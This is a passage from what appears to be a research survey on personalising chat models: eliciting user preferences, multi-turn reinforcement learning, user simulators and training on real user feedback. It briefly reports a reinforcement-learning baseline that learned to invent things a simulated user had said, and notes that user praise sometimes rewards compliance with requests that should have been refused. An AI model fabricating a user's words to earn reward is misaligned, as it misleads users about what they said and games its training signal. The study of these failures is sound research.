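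Personalising also reduced accuracy somewhat. The models solved 65.2% of the problems with no information about the user, 61.8% with the full list of preferences, and 60.1% when they had to ask about the preferences. Most of the drop occurred even when the models had the full list, perhaps because following instructions about style makes the problems harder to solve. Newer models may do better on all of these measures.

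### Using what other people want

Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, used four of *PrefDisco*'s problem sets and moved the questioning out of the language model. A "cold start" is a conversation with a user for whom the system has no history. Their method, CAPE (Cold-start Adaptive Preference Elicitation), relies on correlations between preferences. People who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too, so the system can learn about several preferences from one answer.

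1. Before it meets the user, CAPE learns from the complete preference profiles of many other people. For each problem, it considers 15 criteria, such as humour or formal definitions, and estimates how people's ratings of each one vary with their ratings of the others.
2. For a new user, it starts from what people in general want. It scores each criterion by how much an answer would reduce its uncertainty, and uses these scores to choose a question.
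3. The user rates that criterion from 1 to 5 or expresses no preference. CAPE updates its estimates for all the remaining criteria and chooses the next question.
4. After five questions, CAPE predicts the whole profile, including the criteria it never asked about. A language model then writes an answer to suit that profile.

The update is easiest to follow in a version that assumes a fixed number of user types. After the user gives rating $v_t$ on criterion $a_t$, Bayes' rule revises the probability of each type $k$, and the new probabilities determine the prediction for any other criterion $c$:

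$$P(k \mid H_t) \propto P(v_t \mid a_t, k)\, P(k \mid H_{t-1}), \qquad P(v_c \mid H_t) = \sum_k P(v_c \mid k)\, P(k \mid H_t)$$

Suppose a user is equally likely to be casual or formal, and that 80% of formal users want formal definitions but only 10% of casual users do. Before CAPE asks anything, there is a 45% chance that the user wants formal definitions. The user then rejects a conversational tone, which makes them 90% likely to be formal. The chance that they want formal definitions rises to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73%, although CAPE has not asked about definitions.

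The version used for the published results has a small linear regression for each criterion instead of types. The inputs to each regression are whether the user has rated each of the 14 other criteria and, if so, the rating. Each regression has 29 parameters, including a constant, so the about 400 criteria across the four problem sets require roughly 12,000 parameters in total.

Bose and colleagues compared CAPE with Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning to train the Llama model to ask questions, scoring only the final answer. In one example, two simulated users want to know why someone might walk to work instead of driving. Both methods first ask about a conversational tone, which only the first user wants. CAPE then asks the first user about humour and real-world examples, and the second about formal definitions and structure, and finds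 all three of each user's preferences. The trained Llama model asks both users the same five questions, and finds one of the first user's preferences and none of the second's.

The next table gives the average fit over the four problem sets, again on a scale from the generic answer to full knowledge of the user.

| Method | Average fit |
|---|---|
| Generic answer | 0% |
| Llama 3.1, with a prompt to ask questions | 25% |
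| Llama 3.1, after reinforcement learning | 68.5% |
| Average preferences of the population, no questions | 75.5% |
| CAPE, five questions | 80.8% |
| Full knowledge of the user's preferences | 100% |

CAPE also needed fewer questions to reach the same fit as the trained Llama model, 2.5 times fewer on mathematics and seven times fewer on medicine. On the other two sets, the Llama model's fit after 15 questions was still worse than CAPE's after one. This is probably because the two methods learn from different feedback. The Llama model learns from a single score after five questions, which does not show which of them helped, and 15 criteria allow 360,360 different sequences of five. CAPE learns from complete profiles, which give the right value for each criterion separately.

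Most of the benefit in this test came from knowing what people tend to want, so the headline comparison makes questions look more useful than they were. A system that asked nothing and used the population's average preferences beat the trained Llama model on three of the four sets, and CAPE's five questions improved on that system by only about five points. Choosing the questions carefully added even less, since five well-chosen questions did about as well as six random ones.

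The test also suited CAPE because the simulated users gave consistent ratings on a fixed list of criteria, while real users can contradict themselves or want something not on the list. The reinforcement-learning baseline depended on the simulator too. With a more cooperative simulated user, it learned to invent things the user had said earlier.

### Who loses when the system fills in defaults

The population average does well on average, but it does badly for people whose tastes are unusual. Park and colleagues study this with an economic model. Each user has $n$ yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes. Members mostly share their group's taste, but each of their preferences deviates from it with probability $p$. The system asks about $k$ preferences and guesses the rest. If it guesses $B$ of them wrong, the user's benefit is

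$$U = n - k - B$$

so a question costs as much as a wrong guess.

With ten preferences, $p = 0.1$ and equally large groups, a system that asks nothing gets half of the preferences right, for an average benefit of 5. One question usually reveals the user's group and raises the benefit to 7.4. A second question lowers it to 6.6, because asking it subtracts more than the answer adds.

Now suppose that 90% of users belong to one group. A system that asks nothing can give everyone what the majority wants, for an average benefit of 8.2. Asking any question lowers that average, but without questions the benefit differs greatly between the groups.

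| Questions | Typical majority user | Typical minority user | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

Asking two questions would make minority users far better off but everyone else moderately worse off. A system designed to maximize the average benefit to users won't ask those questions.

Park and colleagues then give more weight to the users who are worst off, with a parameter $\gamma$ that sets how much inequality matters. As $\gamma$ rises from zero, the best number of questions can at first increase, but it falls again at very high values. Asking about everything would make all users equal, but with a net benefit of zero, because the burden of each question would equal its gain.

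The researchers also tested their approach on real preferences, using 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The system had to identify each person's top two, and each question counted as 0.3 of a wrong guess. Asking four questions was best for the average user, but the best number rose to nine with $\gamma = 5$ and to all ten with $\gamma = 10$. The right number of questions therefore depends partly on fairness, which average satisfaction does not measure.

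The model assumes that all users mind questions equally and that the system asks all its questions before it produces anything. Both simplifications matter in conversation. In a chat, a draft can take the place of a question. If the organiser receives a short invitation with jokes and replies "that's perfect", the chatbot has learned what length to use without asking. Image generators often show several versions at once for the same reason.

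### When the system already knows something about the user

Later in a conversation, or in a new one with saved notes, the system has some evidence of what the user likes, but that evidence may be weak or out of date. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, sort it into three states. A preference is established if the user has stated it and nothing contradicts it, uncertain if the evidence is ambiguous, and revised if newer evidence has replaced it. In their example, a woman says that she prefers savoury food. Later she mentions exploring local bakeries, and later still that she has come to enjoy something sweet. When she asks where to eat, an assistant can use one of five strategies:

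- **Exploit:** act on the known preference and recommend a bakery for its mushroom galette.
- **Elicit:** ask for missing information, such as whether she wants something hot and substantial or something lighter.
- **Confirm:** check whether she is still in the mood for savoury food.
- **Hedge:** offer two different places and let her choose.
- **Recalibrate:** acknowledge that her taste seems to have changed, and start afresh.

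To find out which of these strategies people prefer, the researchers showed annotators 500 dialogues in five languages, with replies that followed different strategies. Three annotators judged each dialogue, giving about 1,500 judgments in total. The table shows how often they preferred each strategy.

| State of the preference | Exploit | Elicit | Confirm | Hedge | Recalibrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
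| Established | 90.4% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Uncertain | 8.5% | 27.0% | 28.4% | 26.6% | 9.5% |
| Revised | 6.2% | 20.0% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 26.2% |

When a preference was established, people wanted the assistant to act on it without further questions (exploit). When the evidence was uncertain or revised, few wanted this, but they did not agree on an alternative. Dey and colleagues therefore accept any of three strategies for an uncertain preference (elicit, confirm or hedge) and any strategy except exploit for a revised one.

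They then tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in conversations with simulated users. In one test, the models chose among four ready-made replies, two of which used an acceptable strategy. The models picked an acceptable reply 85.4% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for random choice. In the other test, the models wrote their own replies. Their strategy was acceptable in 83.1% of cases when the user's preference was established, but in only 36.9% when it was uncertain and 47.9% when it had been revised. GPT-5.4 did best on uncertain and revised preferences, with 62% and 68% respectively.

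These scores are below chance. Picking one of the five strategies at random would score 60% for uncertain preferences and 80% for revised ones. The models scored lower because they mostly kept acting on the old preference, which was the main strategy in 59% of replies when preferences were uncertain and 52% when they were revised. The models could write the other kinds of reply, since they followed a given strategy on 95% of turns when the researchers named one.

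However, the scoring is strict because it counts only the most prominent strategy in each reply, and many replies both make a recommendation and ask a question. If a reply gets credit for any acceptable strategy it contains, the scores rise to 49.1% and 57.4%. For a minor request, such as where to have lunch, a suggestion with a brief question may well suit the user better than a question alone.

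Dey and colleagues tried five ways of fixing the problem without training, and none helped consistently. They gave the models definitions of the strategies, worked examples, instructions to reason step by step, or a correct list of which preferences were established, uncertain or revised. They also had the models write five replies and kept the best. Worked examples raised the score for revised preferences by 4.7 percentage points but lowered it for established ones by 3.4, so the models became more cautious even where caution was unnecessary. The correct list had almost no effect, which suggests that the models did not lack information about the user.

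Tests on four smaller open models had similar results. Simple classifiers could use a model's internal activity to identify the state of the evidence with 80.5% accuracy (chance is 33.3%) and the strategy of the coming reply with 70.0% (chance is 20%). But the two signals were almost unrelated, and removing the first barely changed which strategies the models used. Like one of the models trained on flight recommendations, these models held information about the user but hardly used it.

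The researchers therefore trained the connection directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded good replies, raised the four models' average score over all three states from 48.0% to 55.5%. They then added a second reward. A classifier used the model's internal activity over the first eight tokens of a reply to estimate which strategy the reply would use. The reward was higher when this estimate was closer to the spread of human choices in the table above. With both rewards, the average rose to 65.5% on users who had not appeared in training. GPT-5.4 scored 73% without this training, but it is probably a far larger model. Language models graded the replies and played the users, so it is unclear how much of the improvement real people would notice.

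## How are models trained to serve a user over a whole conversation?

Chat models often fail to ask when a preference is uncertain, probably in part because their usual training scores each reply separately.

Suppose a user makes a vague request. An immediate answer is worth 0.6 to them. If the model asks a question first, its answer is worth 0.9, minus 0.1 for the user's time and trouble, so asking is worth 0.8 over the whole conversation. If the training reward measures only how well each reply meets the request, the immediate answer scores 0.6 and the question scores 0. The model therefore learns to answer immediately, even though users would be better off if it asked.

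To solve this, the reward has to depend on how the conversation turns out. A fixed bonus for questions would not work, because the value of a question depends on what the model does afterwards. If the model used the user's reply badly and its later answer was worth only 0.65, asking would be worth 0.55 overall, less than answering immediately. *PrefDisco* found that asking often leaves the user with a worse answer.

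### Comparing whole conversations

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback*, move the judgment to the end of the conversation. They point out that a rater can hardly tell whether a question was a good move without seeing how the user replies and what the model does next. Their method is multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO):

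1. The model holds two conversations from the same starting point.
2. A preference model, which has learned from earlier comparisons of whole conversations, estimates the probability that one is better than the other.
3. Another network learns to predict this result from an unfinished conversation, which shows whether a particular reply improved the prospects.
4. Training makes the replies with better prospects more likely, and the process starts again with new conversations.

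If $x$ is the conversation so far and $y$ a possible reply, each update has the form

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \mu(y \mid x)^{\alpha\eta}\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1-\alpha\eta}\; e^{\eta Q_t(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the current policy and $\mu$ is the original model. $Q_t(x,y)$ is the probability that a conversation continuing with $y$ beats one generated by the current policy, minus a penalty for diverging from $\mu$. The step size is $\eta$, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the policy is pulled back toward $\mu$. Suppose the current policy and the original model both ask a question half the time and answer at once otherwise. Conversations win with probability 0.6 if the model asks and 0.4 if it answers at once. With $\eta = 1$, the odds of asking rise from 1 to $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$, so the model now asks 55% of the time.

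The method compares conversations with each other instead of scoring each one, because preferences do not always form a ranking. Raters as a group may prefer a short draft to a funny one, a funny one to a formal one, and a formal one to a short one, and no set of scores can represent that circle. MTPO looks for a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, once the penalty for straying is included. Shani and colleagues prove that MTPO converges to this equilibrium and that the remaining distance after $t$ updates is at most proportional to $1/(t+1)$. The proof does not cover neural networks, because it assumes that the algorithm can store a separate entry for every possible state of a conversation.

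A neural version of MTPO was tested on simulated lessons, in which a teacher explains a topic to a student without knowing at first how the student prefers to learn, such as through discussion rather than lectures. Small language models played both parts. Although the paper's title mentions "human feedback", a larger language model, Gemini Ultra, compared the lessons. It preferred those of the MTPO teacher to those of a teacher trained on separate replies 95% of the time when the teachers had 3 billion parameters, and 72% of the time when they had 770 million. The rater for the separate replies had been told to consider their effect on the whole conversation, but this worked less well than showing the rater how the conversation turned out.

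In a second test, the model played a car dealer trying to sell at the highest price. The model trained with MTPO, using only comparisons, reached an average price score of 58.6, about the same as the 58.4 of a model trained on the price itself. Higher prices don't benefit the customer, so rewarding whole conversations helps users only if the judge prefers conversations that are good for them.

Training on the entire conversation does not always work better than training on one step. In *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (2025), a theoretical successor to MTPO, training on the entire conversation gave a slight early advantage on a benchmark of multi-turn chats but ended with about the same win rate. This may be because early replies in those chats had little effect on what came later. *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) describes another successor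 that does not need the extra network in step 3.

### Training a judge of conversations

Comparing two long conversations takes human raters much longer than comparing two replies, so public preference datasets consist mostly of comparisons between single replies or between conversations that differ only in the last turn. Training on these comparisons does little to teach a reward model to judge whether the earlier turns went well.

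In *MUSIC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generate the missing comparisons automatically. They have one language model continue the opening of an existing conversation twice, for up to five turns each time, while another plays the user. In the good version, the assistant answers what the user asked. In the bad version, it secretly receives a similar but different request at every turn and answers that instead, so its replies are fluent but don't quite address what the user asked.

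The researchers added about 31,000 such pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a reward model on both. They used this model to choose the best of several candidate replies at each of three turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the resulting conversations above those chosen by a reward model trained without the new pairs. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, which mostly tests judgments of single replies, also rose slightly, from 85.7% to 87.2%.

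Gemini 1.5 Pro also wrote the training conversations and simulated the user in the test, so part of the gain may reflect that model's biases. The bad conversations also all go wrong in the same way, so a reward model trained on them could learn to detect an assistant that writes a reminder when the party organiser wanted an invitation, but still miss one that keeps leaving out the jokes after she has asked for them back.

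### Simulating what happens next

A judge of complete conversations does not by itself show how much one reply contributed. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, estimate this by simulating several continuations of the conversation after each candidate reply. If $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation up to and including the model's reply $m_j$, $t^f$ is a possible continuation and $g$ is the user's goal, the reward for the reply is

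$$\text{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{t^f \sim P(\cdot \mid t_{1:j})}\big[R^*(t_{1:j} \cup t^f \mid g)\big]$$

The conversation's own reward $R^*$ has three parts:

$$R^*(t \mid g) \approx S(t, g) - \min[\lambda \cdot \text{tokens}(t),\, 1] + R_{\text{LLM}}(t)$$

$S$ measures how well the final product meets the goal, for example whether the code works. The middle term penalizes conversations that make the user read and write a lot, and $R_{\text{LLM}}$ is a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

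In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into tokens. The standard model immediately writes code with steps the user didn't request, while the model trained with CollabLLM first asks which method the user wants. The code is rated higher for immediate helpfulness. Both replies score zero on a test of correctness, because the code is wrong and the question contains no code. The question scores much higher than the code when simulated continuations of the conversation are included, because the user's answer to the question leads to working code.

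Wu, Galley and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on three tasks in which GPT-4o-mini played the user. The table compares the original model, the same model prompted to ask questions, and a version that kept learning from new simulated conversations.

| Task and measure | Original | With prompt | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing: overlap with a target article (BLEU score) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
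| Coding: share of solutions that pass the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The paper's headline gain of 18.5% is relative to the prompted model, and the absolute gains are two to four points. Ratings of interactivity rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 for writing, but the training reward included the same kind of rating.

The study with real people is stronger evidence. Each of 201 participants wrote a document over at least eight turns with one of the three assistants. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut time spent by 10.4%. Participants took longest with the prompted model, partly because it asked unnecessary questions. One CollabLLM user complained of having to repeat information, so the training did not make the model reliably use what people told it.

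Training on coding also made the model ask for clarification more often on a different task, answering questions about short texts. It asked in 52.8% of ambiguous cases, compared with 16.3% for the original model. But it answered only 72.3% of clear questions directly, down from 90.4%. By these figures, the trained model makes the right choice more often than the original only if at least a third of all questions are ambiguous, which is roughly the share of requests in the earlier shopping data that needed a clarifying question.

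Simulating continuations also takes a lot of computation. If training compares two replies at each of five turns, and simulates three two-turn continuations for each reply, one conversation requires 5 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 60 additional exchanges. Wu, Galley and colleagues limited the computation by looking only a few turns ahead, and found two turns a good compromise.

### Which turn deserves the credit?

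A cheaper approach is to run several complete conversations from the same request and compare their final rewards. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, conversation $k$ with reward $R_k$ receives the advantage

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

If two of eight conversations succeed, each success gets a score of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training applies that score to everything the model wrote in the conversation. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) points out that a useful question, a mistake and its later repair therefore all receive the same credit. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

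That paper adds credit for each turn based on the user's next reaction. *EIBench* (2026), which trains models to respond to emotions, rewards each reply for the change it produces in the simulated user's emotional state. Both methods give the model more to learn from without simulating extra continuations. But rewarding immediate reactions can bring back the problem with scoring replies separately, since a question that irritates the user now may prove useful three turns later. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) has the simulated user rate every turn and rewards the average rating, so a well-received answer can make up for an unpopular question.

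Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, learn the credit from final results alone. They train a copy of the model, $\pi_\phi$, so that it assigns higher probability than a fixed reference model to the text of successful conversations. Each turn's score $s_k$ adds up the difference over its tokens, and the final reward $R$ is then divided according to these scores:

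$$s_k = \beta \sum_i \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_{k,i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{k,i})}, \qquad r_k = \frac{e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}\, R$$

When $T = 1$ and the final reward is 0.8, turns with scores of 2, 1 and 0 receive 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07. Even a harmful turn receives a positive share, but training compares that share with those for the same turn in other conversations, so a small share counts against the turn.

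The researchers tested this on a model with 3 billion parameters. Two of the tasks, writing and mathematics, follow CollabLLM's.

| Task | Before training | Same reward for every turn | Reward divided by turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics tutoring (accuracy) | 25.8% | 29.1% | 32.5% |
| Writing (BLEU score) | 25.0 | 37.4 | 44.8 |
| Medical consultation (diagnosis score) | 25.5 | 65.1 | 69.2 |

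For writing and medical consultation, most of the improvement came simply from training on the outcome of the conversation. In mathematics, dividing the reward at random already gave 30.0%, so better credit assignment explains only part of the gain. Three experts marked the best and worst turns in 32 conversations, and the learned scores agreed with 48 of their 64 choices, compared with 16 expected by chance. The method avoids the repeated simulations that other ways of scoring individual steps need. Wang, Chen and colleagues say these simulations take 8 to 10 times as many samples.

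### Learning from written criticism

No way of dividing the reward helps when every attempt fails. All the rewards are then equal, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problems it finds hardest. A person in that position would want to know what went wrong. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MulFeRL*, give the model such criticism during training:

1. The model makes eight attempts at a problem, and a program checks the answers. If only some are right, ordinary GRPO applies.
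2. If all eight are wrong, GPT-4o describes the main error and suggests how to fix it. The model makes eight new attempts with this advice inserted into its reasoning.
3. If only some of the new attempts succeed, GRPO applies to them. If all of them succeed, training makes the new answers more likely relative to the failed ones.
4. If all fail again, the model gets one more round of advice. After that, training skips the problem.

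The model earns a reward only for answers that pass the check, not for following the critic's advice, so bad advice is less likely to do harm. When tested without advice on eight sets of mathematical and scientific problems, a model with 4 billion parameters averaged 68.4% after this training, compared with 61.2% after ordinary GRPO. When a frozen copy of the model replaced GPT-4o as critic during training, the average was still 65.6%. Adding more rounds of advice brought smaller and smaller gains and slowed each training step.

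The loop resembles the process of a user repeatedly sending back drafts, but it relies on a program that can check whether an answer is correct. No such program exists for the tone of an invitation. To use the method for personal preferences, researchers would need another way to confirm that a revision suits the user.

### Learning to infer who the user is

Rewards for whole conversations teach a model to plan, but not to infer a particular user's preferences. Wu, Fung and colleagues (2024) train that skill directly in *Aligning LLMs with Individual Preferences via Interaction*. Their project, ALOE, combines 330 profiles (covering details such as job and interests) with 71 personalities to create 3,310 invented users, or personas.

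GPT-4o plays one of these users for up to ten turns. After each message, another copy of GPT-4o lists the parts of the persona that the conversation has revealed so far. A third copy writes a reply that takes account of only those parts, for example the user's painting but not a daughter the user hasn't mentioned yet. A fourth writes a reply with no information about the persona. The third copy's reply is the preferred one. The conversation continues from one of the two replies at random, so the model being trained also learns to carry on after an impersonal reply.

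The researchers first train a model to imitate the preferred replies. They then use direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model. For a preferred reply $p$ and a rejected reply $r$ after the same conversation $h$, training maximises

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(p \mid h)}{P_{\text{ref}}(p \mid h)} - \log\frac{P_\theta(r \mid h)}{P_{\text{ref}}(r \mid h)}\right]\right)$$

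Training on these pairs raises the probability of the tailored reply relative to the other one, compared with the model before this stage. Because the preferred reply uses only what the user has revealed, the model does not learn to guess details it could not know. But each pair covers a single turn, so the method does not reward asking a question that improves later replies.

For the test, the researchers chose 100 personas that differed clearly from the training ones. GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 to 5 on how well it suited the user.

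| Model | First reply, before and after training | Tenth reply, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 2.87 → 4.05 | 4.70 → 4.98 |
| Llama 3 | 3.38 → 4.06 | 3.46 → 4.29 |
| Mistral | 3.40 → 3.85 | 3.68 → 4.60 |
| OLMo | 2.55 → 4.23 | 2.82 → 4.88 |

The average relative gain over all ten turns was 32.0%, but the models gained about one point on average at both the first reply and the tenth. Most of the benefit was there before they could have learned much about the user, which suggests that training mainly taught a warmer, more personal style. Mistral is the clearest exception, since its gain doubled over the conversation, while Qwen2 had little room left to improve. *TurnWise* (2026) offers a way to separate these effects by comparing a model's reply within a conversation with its reply to an equivalent single request.

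*PB-GRPO* (2026) uses a training set that makes it harder for a model to guess users' preferences from their manner or situation. Its 128 personas have only 32 hidden preferences, each shared by four personas who differ in both. A model that assumes every shy user wants practical advice should do badly with some shy personas.

### Do the gains reach real users?

New personas are a limited test if the same language model invents them, plays them and grades the replies. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained several copies of one small model identically except for the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model following written instructions. Another was a language model first trained on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. The researchers then had 283 people write documents with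 two assistants side by side.

The assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, no better than chance, while the one trained with the more realistic simulated user won 58.1%. The first assistant's score with the role-playing model had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With the realistic simulated user, however, it scored only 72.9, compared with 82.5 for the second assistant. The first assistant had apparently learned to handle a cooperative user who writes clear, orderly messages.

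This result is hard to reconcile with CollabLLM, which also used a role-playing model and still satisfied real people better. The two studies differ in their model, reward and measure of success. CollabLLM's participants rated one assistant over a long conversation, whereas Suh and colleagues' participants chose between two replies at every turn. A choice between replies can undervalue a question for the same reason a one-turn reward does. Both studies also used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so neither shows how much a larger model would gain.

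A user who changes their mind, like the party organiser, would be unusual in most of this training. CollabLLM's writing task scores the final draft against an article chosen in advance, and ALOE's personas keep the same traits throughout the conversation. As with the flight task, a model can do well on both without learning to drop a preference that the user has replaced.

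## How can a user's replies be used to update the model itself?

Companies that run chatbots already hold records of real users correcting answers and changing their minds. When the party organiser complains that a draft is too jolly, the chatbot uses her remark for the next draft and loses it when the session ends, unless it saves a note. A developer could instead use the remark to change the model's weights. Such an update can combine many users' replies to improve one shared model, or adapt the model to her alone.

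### What real conversations contain

Much of this research uses WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. The users got free access in exchange for sharing their logs. Estimates of how much feedback the logs contain vary widely, mainly because researchers define feedback differently.

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang et al., 2024) looked for messages that express satisfaction or dissatisfaction, such as thanks or a demand for a revision. GPT-4 found such signals in about 12.8% of 148,715 multi-turn conversations, and dissatisfaction was two and a half times as common as satisfaction. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025) also counted messages that clarify or refine a request. GPT-4o labelled 26.5% of all user messages as requests for another attempt with feedback, and only 1.25% as praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were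 requests for another attempt with feedback. Liu and colleagues found the highest rate when they labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand, with feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages.

The amount of feedback in users' replies may be growing. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) extracted more than 170,000 pieces of feedback from public chats and found that newer conversations tended to contain more.

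Finding the feedback automatically is harder than these totals suggest. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label every turn of a conversation, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. GPT-4 did better in *WildFeedback*, where it agreed with human labels about as well as people agreed with each other. But its agreement with those labels on dissatisfaction, the more common signal, reached a kappa of only 0.50.

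Praise can be a misleading training signal even when it is correctly identified. Liu and colleagues found that the requests behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than average, because some users praise a model for complying with a request it should have refused. They also tried training one small model, Vicuna, by simply encouraging praised answers and discouraging criticised ones. Its performance stayed almost the same on one benchmark and got worse on another.

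### Turning complaints into training examples

A complaint is usually more informative than praise because it often describes the answer the user wanted. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise what each dissatisfied user wanted and write a new answer to fit. They paired each new answer with the one the user had complained about, creating pairs like those that human raters produce for ordinary preference training. The method yielded 20,281 training examples, some of them mislabelled. In a check of 500 pairs, GPT-4's new answer suited the user's stated preferences better than the original in just over 70% of cases.

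Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of users' complaints helps when training a model. They collected 20,000 WildChat requests where users had complained about the answer. They had GPT-4o-mini answer these requests again, either from scratch or after seeing the complaint, and trained Vicuna to imitate the new answers. As a control, they trained Vicuna on new answers to randomly chosen requests instead.

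| Vicuna's training | MT-Bench score | WildBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Fresh answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| Fresh answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Answers that take account of the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Training on users' complaints improved the model's performance on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, but worsened it on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench users already state clearly what they want, so a model that has learned to look for unstated wishes follows their instructions less closely. Complaints that reflect one user's preferences may add to the problem. For example, a model trained on the vegan correction to the pasta recipe learns to give everyone vegan pasta.

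Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the feedback is better than such results suggest, and that automatic judges don't detect the improvement. They planted errors in 2,000 answers to hard questions and had two models revise them. With feedback that explained the fix, the larger model corrected 95.6% of the errors, compared with 86.3% without feedback, and the smaller model corrected 77.9%, compared with 42.7%. Telling the models only that something was wrong raised their correction rates by 3 and 10 percentage points.

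The researchers then looked at cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error. For planted errors, a strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred that revision in 80.9% of cases for the smaller model but only 54.6% for the larger one. For complaints from real conversations, the figures were 54% and 34%. These are less certain because people often disagreed with the automatic check of whether a revision had resolved the complaint (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for planted errors). But the results for planted errors are enough to show that a judge can miss corrections that a model makes only with a user's feedback.

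### Training one model on many users' replies

Jin and colleagues use real conversations to train a shared model that adapts to a written description of each user. They call the approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). A language model first summarises each user's earlier conversations in a short persona, such as "prefers answers with statistics". Training then uses one of two methods:

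- **User-guided rewrites.** When a user asks for another attempt and gives feedback, the model rewrites its earlier answer accordingly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method used in ALOE, then makes the rewrite more likely than the original.
- **User-based rewards.** Many requests get no feedback. For these, the model writes 64 answers, and a reward model that can read the persona scores them. DPO then favours the best answer over the worst.

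The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and tested it on the last five conversations from each of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 compared the trained model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones on fit with the user's preferences and on overall quality. In the results below, every version of the model had a persona in its prompt.

| Training of Llama 3.1 | Wins on personal fit | Wins overall |
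|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 31.3% |
| Answers rewritten from scratch, without feedback | 54.6% | 47.3% |
| Rewards that ignore the persona | 54.2% | 48.4% |
| User-guided rewrites | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| User-based rewards | 62.3% | 52.5% |

Having the model rewrite its answers without seeing any feedback produced about two-thirds of the overall gain from user-guided rewrites. The feedback itself added about eight points on both measures. In a human study, ten participants preferred the two trained models to the original Llama in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons. They judged other people's conversations, so the study does not show whether the original users would have agreed.

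Filtering mattered more than any other choice. Without it, user-guided rewrites improved the overall win rate by only 2.5 points. The filter discards a rewrite if the reward model scores it below the original answer, and then applies a general test of quality. Jin and colleagues count feedback that departs from common expectations as noise, alongside harmful and inconsistent feedback, so they may be removing some of the unusual tastes that a personal assistant most needs to learn. If the reward model has the weakness that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found in their judge, the filter will also discard some genuine corrections.

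The trained weights are the same for everyone, so the information about a particular user is still in the persona. Training helps the model use that text better. Adding a persona improved Llama's personal fit by 1.6 points before training and by 7.9 points after training on user-guided rewrites.

### Learning from how a reply changes the odds

Rewriting answers and scoring them takes extra models and a lot of computing. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid both. Their method, self-distillation, relies on the model's ability to do better once it has read the user's reply:

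1. The model receives a conversation $x$ and writes an answer $y$. The user replies with $o$.
2. The same model goes over its old answer again, this time with $o$ in its prompt, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer. It writes nothing new. For each token of $y$, it only calculates how likely it would now be to write that token.
3. The logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one is the token's training signal.
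4. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive signal and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. It does this for the original prompt, without $o$, so that the model learns to write the better answer before anyone complains.

In symbols, the signal for token $y_i$ is

$$A_i = \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}, \qquad p_i = P(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}), \qquad q_i = P(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the token's probabilities without and with the reply in view, and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before that token. Suppose the party organiser's first draft opened with "Hooray" and later gave the day as "Saturday". She replies that the draft is too jolly.

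| Token | Probability before her reply | Probability with her reply in view | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooray | 0.30 | 0.03 | −2.3 |
| Saturday | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.18 |

Training makes "Hooray" much less likely in similar situations and "Saturday" slightly more likely. The signal therefore shows which words caused the complaint, which a single score for the whole draft cannot do. If a user asks for a yes or no and objects to a full sentence, the method can penalise the extra words and still reinforce the "yes".

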